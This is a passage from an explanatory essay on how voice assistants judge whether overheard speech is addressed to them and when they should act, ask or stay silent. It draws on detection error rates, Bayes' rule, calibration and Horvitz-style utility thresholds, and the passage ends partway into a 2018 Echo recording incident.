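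The team trained the system on about 80,000 remarks, half of them for the assistant, and tested it on about 37,000 others. Only 12.3% of the genuine requests in the test began with a wake phrase. With Whisper, a speech-recognition model, supplying the sound features, the results were:

| Evidence given to GPT-2 | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Recogniser signals only | 28.09% |
| Transcript only | 12.70% |
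| Sound only | 10.98% |
| Transcript and sound | 8.61% |
| All three | 8.07% |

Recogniser confidence is weak evidence alone but adds a little to the other signals. According to Apple's web summary of *A Multi-signal Large Language Model for Device-directed Speech Detection* by Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, the combined system's equal error rate is 38.9% lower than that of text alone and 20.5% lower than that of audio alone. These are relative reductions, so a fall from 10% to 8% would count as 20%. The fuller paper gives reductions of up to 39% against text and 61% against audio, but the 61% is relative to a different audio model, CLAP, which did badly without the transcript, with an error rate of 19.13%. Combining evidence does reduce errors, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the baseline.

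Rudovic and colleagues, also at Apple, studied follow-up requests in the same year. They recorded 1,300 people working together on tasks such as crosswords and asking an assistant for help. The team divided the recordings into about 245,000 pairs, each made up of a request to the assistant and the next remark. About one in five of the second remarks was also meant for the assistant.

When asked whether the follow-up was meant for the assistant, Vicuna, a language model of the time, wrongly accepted 46.7% of the remarks meant for people, and 74.7% when it also had the previous request. The researchers got better results by adding a final layer that outputs a probability and training the whole model on their labelled pairs. With the threshold set to miss 10% of requests, the false-alarm rate was 8.3% using eight guesses at the follow-up's wording, and 4.8% when the model also had the previous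 request. Across the versions they compared, including the previous request reduced false alarms by roughly 20–40%. Lowering missed requests to 5% raised the best model's false-alarm rate to 16.7%.

*SELMA* replaced the separate stages with one model that detects the wake word, transcribes the speech and determines whether it was meant for the device. Its equal error rate was 0.12% for detecting the wake word and 7.78% for detecting device-directed speech. These figures come from different test sets, but the gap is wide enough to show that detecting a fixed phrase is easier. The model's transcripts were slightly worse than those of a model trained only to transcribe.

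Such figures are hard to compare across tests. In the 2024 paper, Whisper and a larger version of GPT-2 together reached 6.53%. The same combination scored 10.00% in the *SELMA* comparison, which used updated data, so *SELMA*'s 7.78% is an improvement even though it is higher than 6.53%.

A model with billions of parameters is too large to run constantly on a small device. In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) used a technique called distillation, training a detector with about 5 million parameters to match the internal representations and answers of a speech model with 79 million. Distillation reduced the small model's equal error rate by an average of 26% for wake phrases and 19% for follow-ups. The best version had an equal error rate of 1.05% for "Hey Agent", which rose to 4.19% for "Agent" alone and 8.70% for follow-ups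 with no wake phrase.

Language models have improved greatly since 2024. Vicuna needed special training to be useful, but the two better models tested by Al-Ratrout and colleagues in 2026 handled clear remarks almost perfectly without it. In *BEARING*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to identify addressees only matched a 27-billion-parameter model without that training. But the newer models still did little better than chance when the words suited either listener, and better language skills can't recover information the words don't contain.

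### Why most accepted remarks can be mistakes

Suppose an assistant overhears 1,000 remarks, of which 20 are meant for it. Its detector misses 10% of requests and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, close to the best result Rudovic and colleagues reported. The detector accepts 18 of the 20 requests and 49 of the other 980 remarks.

| | For the assistant | Not for the assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
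| Accepted | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Ignored | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 accepted remarks are real requests, or about 27%. Nearly three out of four times that the assistant responds, nobody was talking to it. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(meant, given accepted) = (base rate × (1 − miss rate)) / (base rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

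The *base rate* is the share of all remarks that are meant for the assistant, assumed here to be 2%. The result depends heavily on this figure. In the crossword recordings, the base rate was about 20%. At that rate, with the same two error rates, the assistant would accept 180 requests and 40 other remarks out of 1,000, so 82% of the remarks it accepted would be meant for it.

This helps explain why makers use follow-up windows instead of listening for requests all day. People are more likely to be talking to the assistant in the seconds after an answer, so a smaller share of the remarks the same detector accepts are mistakes. An assistant that dropped the wake word would need a much better detector. If 20 of every 1,000 remarks are meant for it and it misses 10% of those, it correctly accepts 18. For 90% of the accepted remarks to be real requests, it could wrongly accept only 2 of the other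 980, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

The 97% that Kim and colleagues report is also a share of the remarks the system accepted, so it depends on how many requests their recordings contained. In a home where people rarely talk to the device, the same system would score lower.

### Whether 80% means 80%

An assistant that has to weigh up whether to act needs a reliable probability that a remark is meant for it, not just a yes or no. A detector has good *calibration* if about 80% of the remarks it scores at 0.8 are meant for the assistant, and likewise for other scores. Researchers can check this by grouping labelled remarks by score and comparing the scores in each group with the share of remarks that were meant for the assistant.

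A detector can have a low equal error rate and still be badly calibrated. The equal error rate depends only on whether real requests score higher than other remarks. If a maker halved every score and the threshold, the detector would make the same decisions, but a remark with an 80% chance of being for the assistant would score 0.4 instead of 0.8.

The mix of remarks used in training can distort the scores in a similar way. Wagner and colleagues trained their 2024 model on equal numbers of remarks that were and weren't meant for the assistant. If a detector is well calibrated on such a balanced set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the remark is for the assistant. But in a home where only 20 remarks in 1,000 are for the assistant, the odds before hearing the remark are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%, which is far below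 the 90% a designer would assume by taking the score at face value.

Makers can correct for this if they know the base rate. Apple made a similar correction in its 2017 "Hey Siri" detector because the frequencies of speech sounds in the training recordings had little to do with how often a phone would pick them up. The correction is harder for directedness because the base rate changes from home to home and minute to minute. It is high just after Karim sets a timer and very low when the family is out and the television is on. The correction also assumes that requests and background talk each sound the same as they did in training, which may not be true with a new language or in a noisier room.

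### Speech models that may choose not to reply

Several voice models on sale in 2026 process audio directly and can stay silent instead of responding. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* says a feature called proactive audio allows Gemini not to respond if the audio isn't relevant. The feature was a setting in an earlier model and is built into Gemini 3.8 Live, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*.

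A remark can be relevant to an assistant without being addressed to it. In Google Cloud's example, the developer tells the model to join in only when the topic is Italian cooking. Two people talk about food, and the model stays quiet until one of them says they like Italian food and asks, "do you know how to make a pizza?" It then offers a recipe. This follows the developer's instruction, but the speaker may well have been asking the other person.

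In its guide to gpt-realtime-2, a voice model for developers, OpenAI warns that voice agents tend to respond by default, even to television or side conversations. It recommends giving the model a tool called "wait_for_user", which only ends the turn without a reply, to use when speech is addressed to somebody else. If a person is clearly talking to the assistant but the words are unintelligible, the model should ask them to repeat what they said.

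Other systems use a separate filter. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes some filters that compare a voice with the user's own and others that use a language model to judge whether the words are relevant. If Ruth had started the session, a filter that compares voices would remove the television's speech, but also Karim's.

It isn't always clear which cues these speech models rely on. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) tested several, including Moshi and PersonaPlex. Whether those two spoke depended mainly on whether somebody had addressed them directly and whether there was a pause. Rhetorical questions had almost no effect, which suggests the models were not simply reacting to the form of a question. But in *Duplex-MPE* (2026), removing the assistant's name from a request barely changed how often speech models responded.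 They may have inferred the addressee from context or never treated the name as a cue.

When a model stays silent or calls a tool for waiting, the developer doesn't learn how close it came to speaking. Rudovic and colleagues raised the same objection to language models that answer only yes or no, because without a score nobody can choose how many requests to miss in exchange for fewer false alarms. A developer who wants the assistant to be surer before buying coffee than before switching on a lamp has to write that into its instructions or add a detector that produces a probability.

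## When to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant with a reliable probability still has to choose a response, and the right one depends on what each mistake would cost.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives a rule for choosing whether to act, ask or do nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email its user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then opened the calendar, asked a question or did nothing. *Continuous Listening for Unconstrained Spoken Dialog* (Paek, Horvitz and Ringger, 2000) uses decision theory to separate speech meant for a system from speech it overhears. The paper's prototype, Presenter, moved through PowerPoint slides during a spoken presentation, so it had to distinguish commands from the rest of the talk.

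### One threshold from four outcomes

The user either wants an action or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or doesn't. Give each of the four outcomes a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the user, and let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utilities are:

Act: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Do nothing: p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

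Only the differences between outcomes affect the choice. Write B for the gain from a wanted action, which is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). Write C for the loss from an unwanted one, which is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 0.5 if an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, and 0.9 if it does nine times as much harm. B accounts for missed requests because it is the benefit the user loses when the assistant ignores a real request.

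The threshold for acting depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. Failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. The same remark from Ruth could therefore justify a response while she is rushing out of the door but not while she is on the phone to her bank.

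### Adding a question

The assistant can also ask. Let a be the cost of asking when the user did want the action, mostly the time and bother of answering, and i the cost of asking when she didn't. Assume that she answers and that the assistant then does as she says. Compared with doing nothing, the expected gains are:

Act: pB − (1 − p)C

Ask: p(B − a) − (1 − p)i

There are now two thresholds. Asking is better than doing nothing when p > i / (i + B − a), and acting is better than asking when p > (C − i) / (C − i + a). Plotted against p, the expected value of each option is a straight line, and the thresholds are the points where the highest line changes. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help without being told to, extends this to any number of options, some of which may not be best at any probability. Asking is the best option for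 some values of p only if a/B + i/C is less than 1, so a question isn't worth asking if it bothers people as much as the mistake it would prevent.

Unnecessary questions make an assistant worse to use, which is easy to overlook because asking seems safe. In *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, Kim, Wang and colleagues warned that if Alexa asked about every ambiguity, it would ask too many questions and worsen the user's experience. They trained a model to ask only when the user's satisfaction required it. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude also lists needless check-ins on simple tasks among the faults that make an assistant annoying. A question is also useful only if the answer could change what happens next, so an assistant with no access to the family's shopping account has little reason to ask Ruth whether she wants to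 buy coffee.

### Three remarks at 27%

Suppose Ruth makes three remarks on different evenings, each in a follow-up window: "it's dark in here", "we should tell your mum we're late" and "we should order more coffee". Each time, p is 0.27, the share of accepted remarks that were real requests in the earlier base-rate example, and a and i are both 1. The utilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

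| Possible action | B | C | Gain from asking | Gain from acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | 4 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.35 | Act |
| Send the message | 5 | 20 | 0.35 | −13.25 | Ask |
| Buy the coffee | 3 | 50 | −0.19 | −35.69 | Stay silent |

The assistant should turn on the light when p is above 0.20. It should never ask first, because an unwanted question is as annoying as an unwanted light. For the message, it should ask when p is between 0.20 and 0.95 and send it without asking only when p is higher. For the coffee, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.98.

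The assistant stays silent about coffee because B is small. Ruth can easily order the coffee later, so a 27% chance of saving her the trouble doesn't justify an interruption. The loss from an unwanted purchase, C, is large, but it doesn't appear in the threshold between asking and doing nothing. If B were 4, the assistant should ask, however large C was.

The assistant could also take a smaller action. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends that an unsure system do less, but do it correctly. In the kitchen, the assistant might add coffee to the shopping list. If that action has a B of 1.5 and a C of 0.2, its expected gain at a probability of 0.27 is about 0.26, which is better than staying silent.

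### Being addressed and wanting the action

The p in the rule is the probability that the user wants the action, not the directedness detector's probability that she was speaking to the assistant. The two are related as follows:

P(wanted) = P(addressed) × P(wanted given addressed) + P(not addressed) × P(wanted given not addressed)

The three cases above treated the probability that a remark is meant for the assistant as equal to the probability that the speaker wants it to act. They assumed that every remark meant for the assistant was a request it understood, and that people talking to someone else would never welcome its help. If the assistant understood only 70% of the remarks meant for it, the probability that Ruth wants the light on would fall to 0.27 × 0.7, or about 0.19, and the assistant should leave it off. If she would also welcome the light after 5% of the remarks she makes to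 other people, the probability would rise to about 0.23, and the assistant should turn it on.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose Karim's mother falls in the hall and calls, "Karim, I can't get up", while he is out. She isn't speaking to the assistant, but she probably wants help. If B is 1,000 and C is 20, calling an ambulance is better than doing nothing when the probability that she wants help is above about 0.02. Asking whether she needs help may be better still. If she can answer, a is 5 for the delay and i is 1, the assistant should call without asking only when that probability is above 0.79. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that she can't answer, and the assistant would take her silence as a no, a rises to about 105 and the threshold for calling without asking drops to about 0.15.

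A threshold of 0.02 would allow up to 49 needless calls for each real one, and people on television often shout for help. Each false call also takes up a dispatcher's time, which Ruth's utilities leave out. Anthropic sets a more modest default for Claude, which should refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when there is a risk to life, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. This default does not cover placing the call, and it is written for users, which Karim's mother may not be.

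When a user is being sarcastic, she may be very likely to be addressing the assistant but very unlikely to want what she asks for. The assistant has just ordered the wrong coffee, and Ruth says, "Alexa, wonderful, get another hundred bags while you're at it." She is certainly speaking to it, in the imperative and with the wake word, but she doesn't want the bags. An assistant that treated a high directedness score as permission to buy would order them. Silence would also be a poor response, because she is complaining to the assistant and would reasonably expect a reply.

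Help can also be needed and still be unwelcome. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a system that decides when to offer help, estimate the probability that the user needs help and the probability that she would accept it. The system intervenes when:

P(accept) ≥ C / (C + P(need) × M)

Here C is the penalty for an unwanted offer and M the penalty for failing to help when the user needed help and would have accepted it. If C is 1 and M is 4, the threshold is 0.20 when the need is certain and 0.50 when the probability of need is 0.25. In tests by Fu and colleagues, 77% of the system's interventions were appropriate when it used the probabilities of both need and acceptance, compared with 46% when it used only acceptance. They explain that people often accept a useful suggestion that comes at a bad time.

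### An assistant that volunteers facts

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that is usually not being addressed. Jarvis joins a video meeting with a document the group has shared beforehand. If somebody uses the wake word to ask a question, it answers from the document. It also listens to the rest of the discussion and offers a correction when somebody gets a fact wrong, or an answer when nobody knows one. Unlike answers to direct questions, these unprompted remarks must pass a check. By default, Jarvis makes them only if it has detected the same problem twice and nobody has fixed it in the meantime.

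The researchers tested the gate on synthetic discussions of 180 research papers, in which they had planted errors and unanswered questions. Jarvis intervened on 91% of the questions left open and 77% of the false statements left uncorrected. In a live study with 23 people, it intervened 164 times, and all but one of these interventions were correct or partly correct.

Even so, only five of the 23 participants preferred Jarvis to speak up on its own. Ten preferred a mode in which it raised a virtual hand and waited for permission, and eight said it depended. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly. The study was small, and participants always tried the hand-raising mode after the one in which Jarvis spoke without asking, which may have affected their preferences. But the result fits the idea that a group can need a correction and still prefer to decide when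 to hear it.

An assistant may need permission for some actions even when somebody very probably wants them. Tang and colleagues treat authorisation as a hard limit that no expected benefit can override. A system must verify permission rather than infer it from behaviour, and if it doesn't know whether it has permission, it may only ask. On this view, the assistant shouldn't buy coffee based on a remark to Karim, even if it is 99% sure that both of them would be pleased, because how to spend their money is their decision.

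Emergencies are the hardest case for a strict rule against acting without permission, since it would stop the assistant from calling an ambulance for somebody who can't give permission. The household could solve much of this by authorising emergency calls in advance. It could do the same for lights, since few people would want to approve each action. There is a stronger case for requiring a specific request for purchases and messages, because the assistant would be spending the family's money or speaking in its name.

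### Waiting for more evidence

An assistant that stays silent at first can still speak later. If it waits two seconds after Ruth mentions coffee, it may hear Karim say, "I'll get some tomorrow". Suppose he replies within two seconds 70% of the time when she is talking to him and 10% of the time when she is talking to the assistant. For simplicity, this example again treats being addressed and wanting the action as the same thing. If Karim replies, the probability that Ruth is addressing the assistant falls from 0.27 to about 0.05. If he doesn't, it rises to about 0.53, which is enough to justify asking about the coffee.

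Waiting can help even when acting at once looks worthwhile. With the same figures, turning on the light immediately has an expected gain of 0.35. Waiting and turning it on only if Karim says nothing raises this to 0.75, before subtracting any loss from the delay. Waiting is still better unless the delay reduces the light's benefit of 4 by more than about 1.7, as it might if Ruth is about to walk down a dark staircase.

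People often correct their own mistakes, so a short wait can keep an assistant from interrupting unnecessarily. When people corrected themselves in the synthetic discussions, Jarvis stayed silent 97% of the time. After Oh and colleagues removed the parts that made it wait and check for a correction, it spoke before people had corrected themselves in 80% of cases.

Waiting also made Jarvis miss errors. In 44 of the 166 cases where it left a false statement uncorrected, it had decided to wait one more turn and never returned to the problem. In hand-raising mode, Jarvis also had to wait for permission to speak, which typically took 6.5 seconds but took more than 50 seconds one time in ten. Sometimes a participant had already given the correct fact by the time Jarvis spoke.

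The right delay depends on the task. In a study, Horvitz found that LookOut's users wanted a longer wait before an offer of help when they were reading a longer email. The harm from a mistake can also change while an assistant waits. Fu and colleagues point out that missing a chance to help matters more near a deadline, and that an unwanted offer bothers people less once they are visibly stuck. Their own system treats the harm from each mistake as fixed. In a home, waiting also means the assistant has to keep listening, perhaps to a conversation that was never meant for it, and the formulas don't account for this.

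### Recording, speaking and acting

An assistant usually makes several decisions in a row: it starts recording, then perhaps speaks, then perhaps takes an action with lasting effects. Each step needs its own threshold for how sure the assistant must be that it is being addressed, because a mistake does different harm at each step. Recording does not necessarily need the lowest threshold, even though it can go unnoticed, because it can capture private talk from everyone in the room. The decision to record also comes first, when the assistant has the least evidence. A maker can reduce the potential harm by keeping the audio on the device for a few seconds and deleting it unless something shows that it was a request.

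When the assistant carries out a task in many steps, it should decide whether to stop by considering both how likely a mistake is and how easily it could recover from one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that, under standard assumptions about losses, a threshold on a well-calibrated risk score is the best policy for a single decision. But two tasks with the same risk of failure can differ greatly in how easily the agent could recover from an error. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of what Ruth wants at each step of an online coffee order. It should add the coffee to the basket, because it can remove it later, but it should not pay.

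*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by whether the agent can reverse their effects. Some change nothing outside the agent, others can be undone by an action that restores the earlier state, and irreversible ones can't be remedied without unacceptable losses. Tang and colleagues recommend separate levels of permission for reading, drafting, reversible changes, communication with outsiders and irreversible commitments. In the coffee task, the assistant might look up the last order and fill the basket on fairly weak evidence, but need much stronger evidence before it pays.

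The assistant most needs to be certain at the last reversible step. It can easily correct mistakes up to that point, and it will know the brand, quantity and price by then, so asking Ruth would settle more than asking her earlier. *MemTX* (2026) describes a similar design for agents that keep a memory. A gate checks irreversible actions and lets reversible ones through. In the paper's running example, the agent can't issue a refund while its belief that the customer is eligible is still provisional.

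This works only if the irreversible step comes late. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) warns that an early irreversible action can determine which corrections are still possible, and that each assumption an agent fails to check becomes the basis for the next. If the assistant starts by texting Karim's mother to ask which decaffeinated coffee she likes, it can't take the text back, even if Ruth turns out to have been talking to herself. The doubts also compound, as they do for a single remark. If the assistant is 95% sure that Ruth wants coffee and makes four more assumptions about the order, each 95% likely given the earlier ones, the probability that all five are right is only 77%, far below the 98% it needs to buy the coffee without asking. An agent that considers only its latest step would miss this, because it would be 95% sure each time.

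*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a separately trained controller that decides at each turn whether an agent should act, gather evidence, ask or hand over to a person. The researchers train it by returning to the same point in a task, trying each option and recording whether the task succeeds, how much the interaction costs and whether a critical error follows. The controller learns to predict these three results and picks the option with the highest combined utility. Its performance was closely linked to how often it overrode the agent. Trying each option only once can also rank them wrongly, because chance affects the outcome. This method is harder to apply to a household assistant, because nobody can rerun a real situation at home to see what would have happened if the assistant had stayed silent.

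### Guessed costs, and who bears them

These utilities are guesses. Nobody knows whether an unwanted message is 20 times as bad as an unwanted light, and the ratio surely differs from one family to another. But a designer who chooses a confidence threshold without estimating utilities still assumes them. An assistant that always acts when it is more than 80% sure it is being addressed treats an unwanted action as four times as harmful as a wanted one is helpful, whether it is turning on a light or making a purchase.

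Many decisions also stay the same when the guesses are wrong. At a probability of 0.27, the assistant should ask about the message whether C is 2, 20 or 200. Smaller errors can change the other two decisions. The assistant should ask about the light if C is above about 1.4 rather than the guessed 1, and about the coffee if B is above 3.7 rather than the guessed 3. A designer can run the same check to see which guesses need more research. LookOut's users could also enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

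There is some evidence that carefully derived thresholds can do worse than a simple one. Fu and colleagues tested three thresholds on a language model that they hadn't trained for the task, using 233 recorded sequences of people coding, writing and going about daily life. A fixed threshold of 0.5 had an F1 score of 81%. A threshold derived from costs alone scored 47%, and one that also used the probability of need scored 70%.

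Fu and colleagues blame poorly calibrated probabilities rather than the utilities, and report that variable thresholds do better than fixed ones after training. The published figures don't fully settle whether calibration is the problem, because training also changed other things about the model. Calibration on its own raised the trained model's score only from 85% to 87%. Other language models did the main scoring, and none of the tests involved overheard speech. The results are a good reason not to derive a precise threshold from an unreliable probability, but they are weaker evidence about how much harm comes from guessing the utilities.

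Another objection is that Horvitz's utilities are the user's, but some of the losses fall on other people. If a false activation records the neighbour, Ruth may lose nothing. The simplest reply is to add the neighbour's loss to C. If Ruth loses 1 from an unwanted recording, the neighbour loses 4, and B is 4, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.56. This may still be the wrong way to treat the neighbour, because a benefit to Ruth may not be able to outweigh the neighbour's consent, like the couple's authority over their money.

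Small intrusions also add up. If the 18 real requests and 49 mistakes in the base-rate example all concerned the light, the total gain would be 18 × 4 − 49 × 1 = 23. Under the rule, this is a success, even though the light came on 49 times when nobody wanted it. The fortieth mistake might annoy the family much more than the first, and if the average loss rose above about 1.5, the total would be negative.

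Tang and colleagues suggest setting a limit on an assistant's interruptions, questions and losses of privacy over time. Each intrusion then carries a penalty, set so that the expected total stays within the limit. In the three cases above, a penalty of 0.5 for every unwanted action or question would be enough to keep the assistant silent about the light and the message as well as the coffee.

The last objection is that a company that earns more when people use its assistant more has a reason to overstate B and understate C when it sets the thresholds. It can then point to high acceptance rates as proof that people want the help. Tang and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't automatically maximise engagement or acceptance, since a high acceptance rate can come from persuasive defaults or from choosing people who say yes easily. The data are also lopsided, because missed requests leave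 little trace.

Horvitz's rule can't prevent this, because it works equally well with utilities that favour the company. But it makes the assumptions explicit, so an outside auditor with access to them could ask why an unwanted purchase is given so little weight. Letting users set the thresholds, as LookOut did, gives them more control, but a family that never opens the settings will still have the thresholds the company chose.

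## Ways to check before acting, and ways to undo

An assistant can check in several ways, and some disturb people little enough to be worthwhile when a spoken question isn't. The formulas for acting and asking leave out these differences because they treat a question as one option with a single penalty. Suppose Ruth says "we should order more coffee" to Karim while the follow-up window is open. The table lists eight things the assistant could do, roughly from least to most intrusive.

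| Response | What it costs Ruth, who was talking to Karim | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare silently, by filling a basket but not paying | No interruption, but the assistant processes her remark | Nothing from her, only the price and whether coffee is already on order |
| Show a light | A glance, if she sees it | Very little, because she may not have looked |
| Play a short tone | A small distraction for everyone in the room | A little more, because people facing away can hear it |
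| Hesitate ("So…") | A break in the conversation | Whether she turns to the device or carries on with Karim |
| Ask "Was that for me?" | She has to answer or ignore it | Whether she was addressing it, but not what she wants |
| Ask "Shall I order coffee?" | The same, and everyone hears what it thinks she wants | Whether she wants the action, whoever she was talking to |
| Announce the order and allow time to cancel | She has to object or pay | A lot if she objects, much less if she says nothing |
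| Order, then offer to undo | She has to notice the order and reverse it | Whether she reverses it, but only after the mistake |

### Quiet signals

Horvitz describes a manual mode in which LookOut could silently prepare an action and put a red check mark on its icon instead of stepping in. Users could hover over the icon to see what it had planned, or ignore it if they were busy. A kitchen speaker with a screen could similarly show a line about coffee for a minute and then remove it.

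A light can also show how sure the assistant is. *DeepListener* (Horvitz and Paek, 2000) describes a system that considers the consequences of mishearing someone when it decides whether to ask for clarification. *Natural Communication about Uncertainties in Situated Interaction* (Pejsa, Saw and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system had a glowing on-screen lens that changed colour with its confidence and its readiness to listen.

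Light cues can still be uncomfortable, though. *Push or Light* (2025) compared two ways of prompting 15 people to stand up after sitting for a long time. Ten found the dimming room lights uncomfortable, but only three said so about a phone notification. A small light ring on the speaker would bother Ruth less than a flickering ceiling lamp, but she is more likely to miss it while facing the cupboard.

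Jarvis, the meeting assistant, plays a brief tone when it detects its wake word, so people know they don't need to repeat themselves. It can also silently offer to speak by raising its hand. Oh and colleagues report that participants rated Jarvis 3.57 when it spoke directly and 4.70 when it raised its hand, on a five-point scale where higher meant less intrusive. All participants tried the raised hand second, which may explain part of the difference.

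### Hesitating to gain time

In *Managing Human-Robot Engagement with Forecasts and… um… Hesitations*, Bohus and Horvitz (2014) had a robot say "um" or "so" when it was unsure how to go on, as people do. The robot gave directions by the lifts in a Microsoft building, and it often couldn't detect whether people were leaving or had only turned to look where it was pointing. Its uncertainty was about the end of a conversation, but the assistant in the kitchen has a similar problem, since it also can't detect whether it is part of the exchange.

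The robot estimated the probability that a person was leaving. If the estimate was low, it carried on. If the estimate was in the middle range, it collected more evidence from its camera while it said "So…" or "Let's see…" or, at somewhat higher values, paused. If the estimate was high, it said goodbye. If the person turned out to be staying and more than two seconds had passed, the robot said "Sorry!" before its next question.

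Over 19 days, the robot chose at random among four versions of this behaviour in 509 conversations. An annotator watched the recordings and marked which endings were awkward, usually because the robot kept talking to someone who was walking away.

| Version | Awkward endings | Robot ended too early |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 47.4% | 12.0% |
| Simple rule with hesitations | 40.7% | 12.2% |
| Trained forecast | 41.6% | 16.8% |
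| Trained forecast with hesitations | 22.7% | 17.2% |

Hesitating helped most when the robot also predicted who was about to leave. But a hesitation can also cause the interruption it was meant to avoid. Some people who were already leaving turned round when they heard "So…", and a few stopped walking. If the assistant says "So…" after Ruth mentions coffee, she may stop talking to Karim and turn towards the shelf, which would then look like evidence that she had been addressing the assistant.

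### How LookOut asked, waited and withdrew

At medium confidence, LookOut asked whether the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. In its most sociable mode, an animated character appeared on the screen and asked the question aloud. If the user said "sure" or "do it", LookOut created the appointment and left it open for correction. If the user said "nah" or "go away", or closed the email, the character nodded and disappeared.

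If there was no answer, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and withdrew. How long it waited depended on how likely it estimated the user was to want help. It also stayed longer if it detected "hmm" or "uh", which it treated as signs that the user was thinking. Horvitz compares the intended manner to that of a courteous butler, who notices when someone is too busy to reply.

Withdrawing is a sensible default for coffee, because Ruth's silence probably means she isn't interested or wasn't talking to the assistant. Jarvis has a fixed limit of 60 seconds. If nobody calls on it in that time, it lowers its hand and discards the remark, as it did with 9 of the 164 interventions it planned in live meetings.

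LookOut's task was easier than a kitchen speaker's in one respect, because the person who opened the email was almost certainly the person answering the question. In a kitchen, "hmm" might come from Karim wondering how long the pasta has left, not from someone answering the speaker.

### Finding out what the doubt is about

A good question depends on what the assistant is unsure of. Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, divide this uncertainty into four levels, drawing on Herbert Clark's work on conversation:

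- **Channel:** whether the speaker and listener are attending to each other.
- **Signal:** whether the listener has caught the words.
- **Intention:** what the speaker means by them.
- **Conversation:** what the speaker is proposing that the two of them do together, such as one ordering coffee for the other.

The 1999 system could represent an open channel with or without a clear signal, or no channel at all. Paek and Horvitz's *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* describes a later version, Quartet, which added the case of a signal without a channel, as when the assistant hears every word of Ruth's remark to Karim. The system could then ignore the speech as overheard. It could also wait for more information, ask, look confused so that the user would explain, or say what it was about to do.

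An assistant that doesn't distinguish unclear requests from speech not meant for it may respond to the wrong problem. The smartwatch assistant in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* gave a stock reply to about 6–7% of requests. Most of the distinct utterances behind these replies were not meant for the assistant, so asking the speaker to rephrase would have been an interruption. Fewer than 2% were requests too vague to act on or several requests mixed together, the cases where a clarifying question makes most sense. A simple text classifier told intended from unintended utterances with about 91% accuracy, and could run before the assistant says anything.

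Pejsa and colleagues built an assistant that identifies why it is uncertain. For example, if it can't determine what a visitor wants because it couldn't tell which of two people spoke, it can use its animated face and gaze to show its uncertainty and turn to the person best placed to help. They showed the method working in a sample conversation, which doesn't establish how often it would work.

The levels also help the assistant choose between "Was that for me?" and "Shall I order coffee?" Paek and Horvitz, following Clark, argue that success at one level is evidence of success at every level below it. If Ruth says yes in answer to the second question, she must be attending to the assistant and have understood it. An answer to the first question gives evidence only about the channel, so the assistant would still have to find out what she wanted. "Was that for me?" is better when the assistant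 has no good guess about the request, or when saying its guess aloud could reveal something private to a visitor.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

An *explicit confirmation* is a question the user must say yes to before the assistant acts. After Ruth's remark, the assistant asks, "Shall I order a bag of the usual coffee?" and does nothing unless she agrees. With an *implicit confirmation*, the assistant states the action and goes ahead unless somebody stops it. It says, "I'm ordering a bag of the usual coffee," and changes the order if Ruth says, "No, decaf." If she says nothing, it buys the usual coffee.

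*Beyond Words* (2026), a study of 49 people and three voice-assistant personalities, includes examples of explicit and implicit confirmation. One assistant asks, "Just to confirm, did you mean" and then repeats the reminder with its day and time. Another announces a reminder for 9 PM and changes it to 9 AM when the user objects. The third says only "Reminder created", even if it misheard. An implicit confirmation has to include the details that could be wrong so that the user can correct them.

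Implicit confirmation is quicker when the assistant is right, since Ruth doesn't have to reply, but it relies on people objecting when the assistant is wrong. For the message to Karim's mother, with the same illustrative utilities and a 27% probability that Ruth wants it sent, asking had an expected gain of 0.35. Suppose announcing the message lowers her utility by 1 if she doesn't want it sent, as a question would, and by nothing if she does. Announcing is then better than asking only if somebody stops more than 98% of the unwanted messages. That is a lot to expect of people who are cooking, and if the words came from a television in an empty room, nobody will be there to object.

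The assistant can reasonably use implicit confirmation when it is already fairly sure it is being addressed and a missed objection would do little harm. For example, it can say "Adding coffee to the list" and go ahead unless someone objects. For a purchase or a message, it should cancel the action if no one responds.

### The Echo that misheard a yes

Explicit confirmation has its own weakness, as a case from 2018 illustrates. The television station KIRO 7 reported that a couple in Portland, Oregon, had Amazon devices in every room to control their heating, lights and security system. One of the husband's employees called from Seattle and told them to unplug the devices because he had received recordings of a conversation in their home. They didn't believe him until he mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors.

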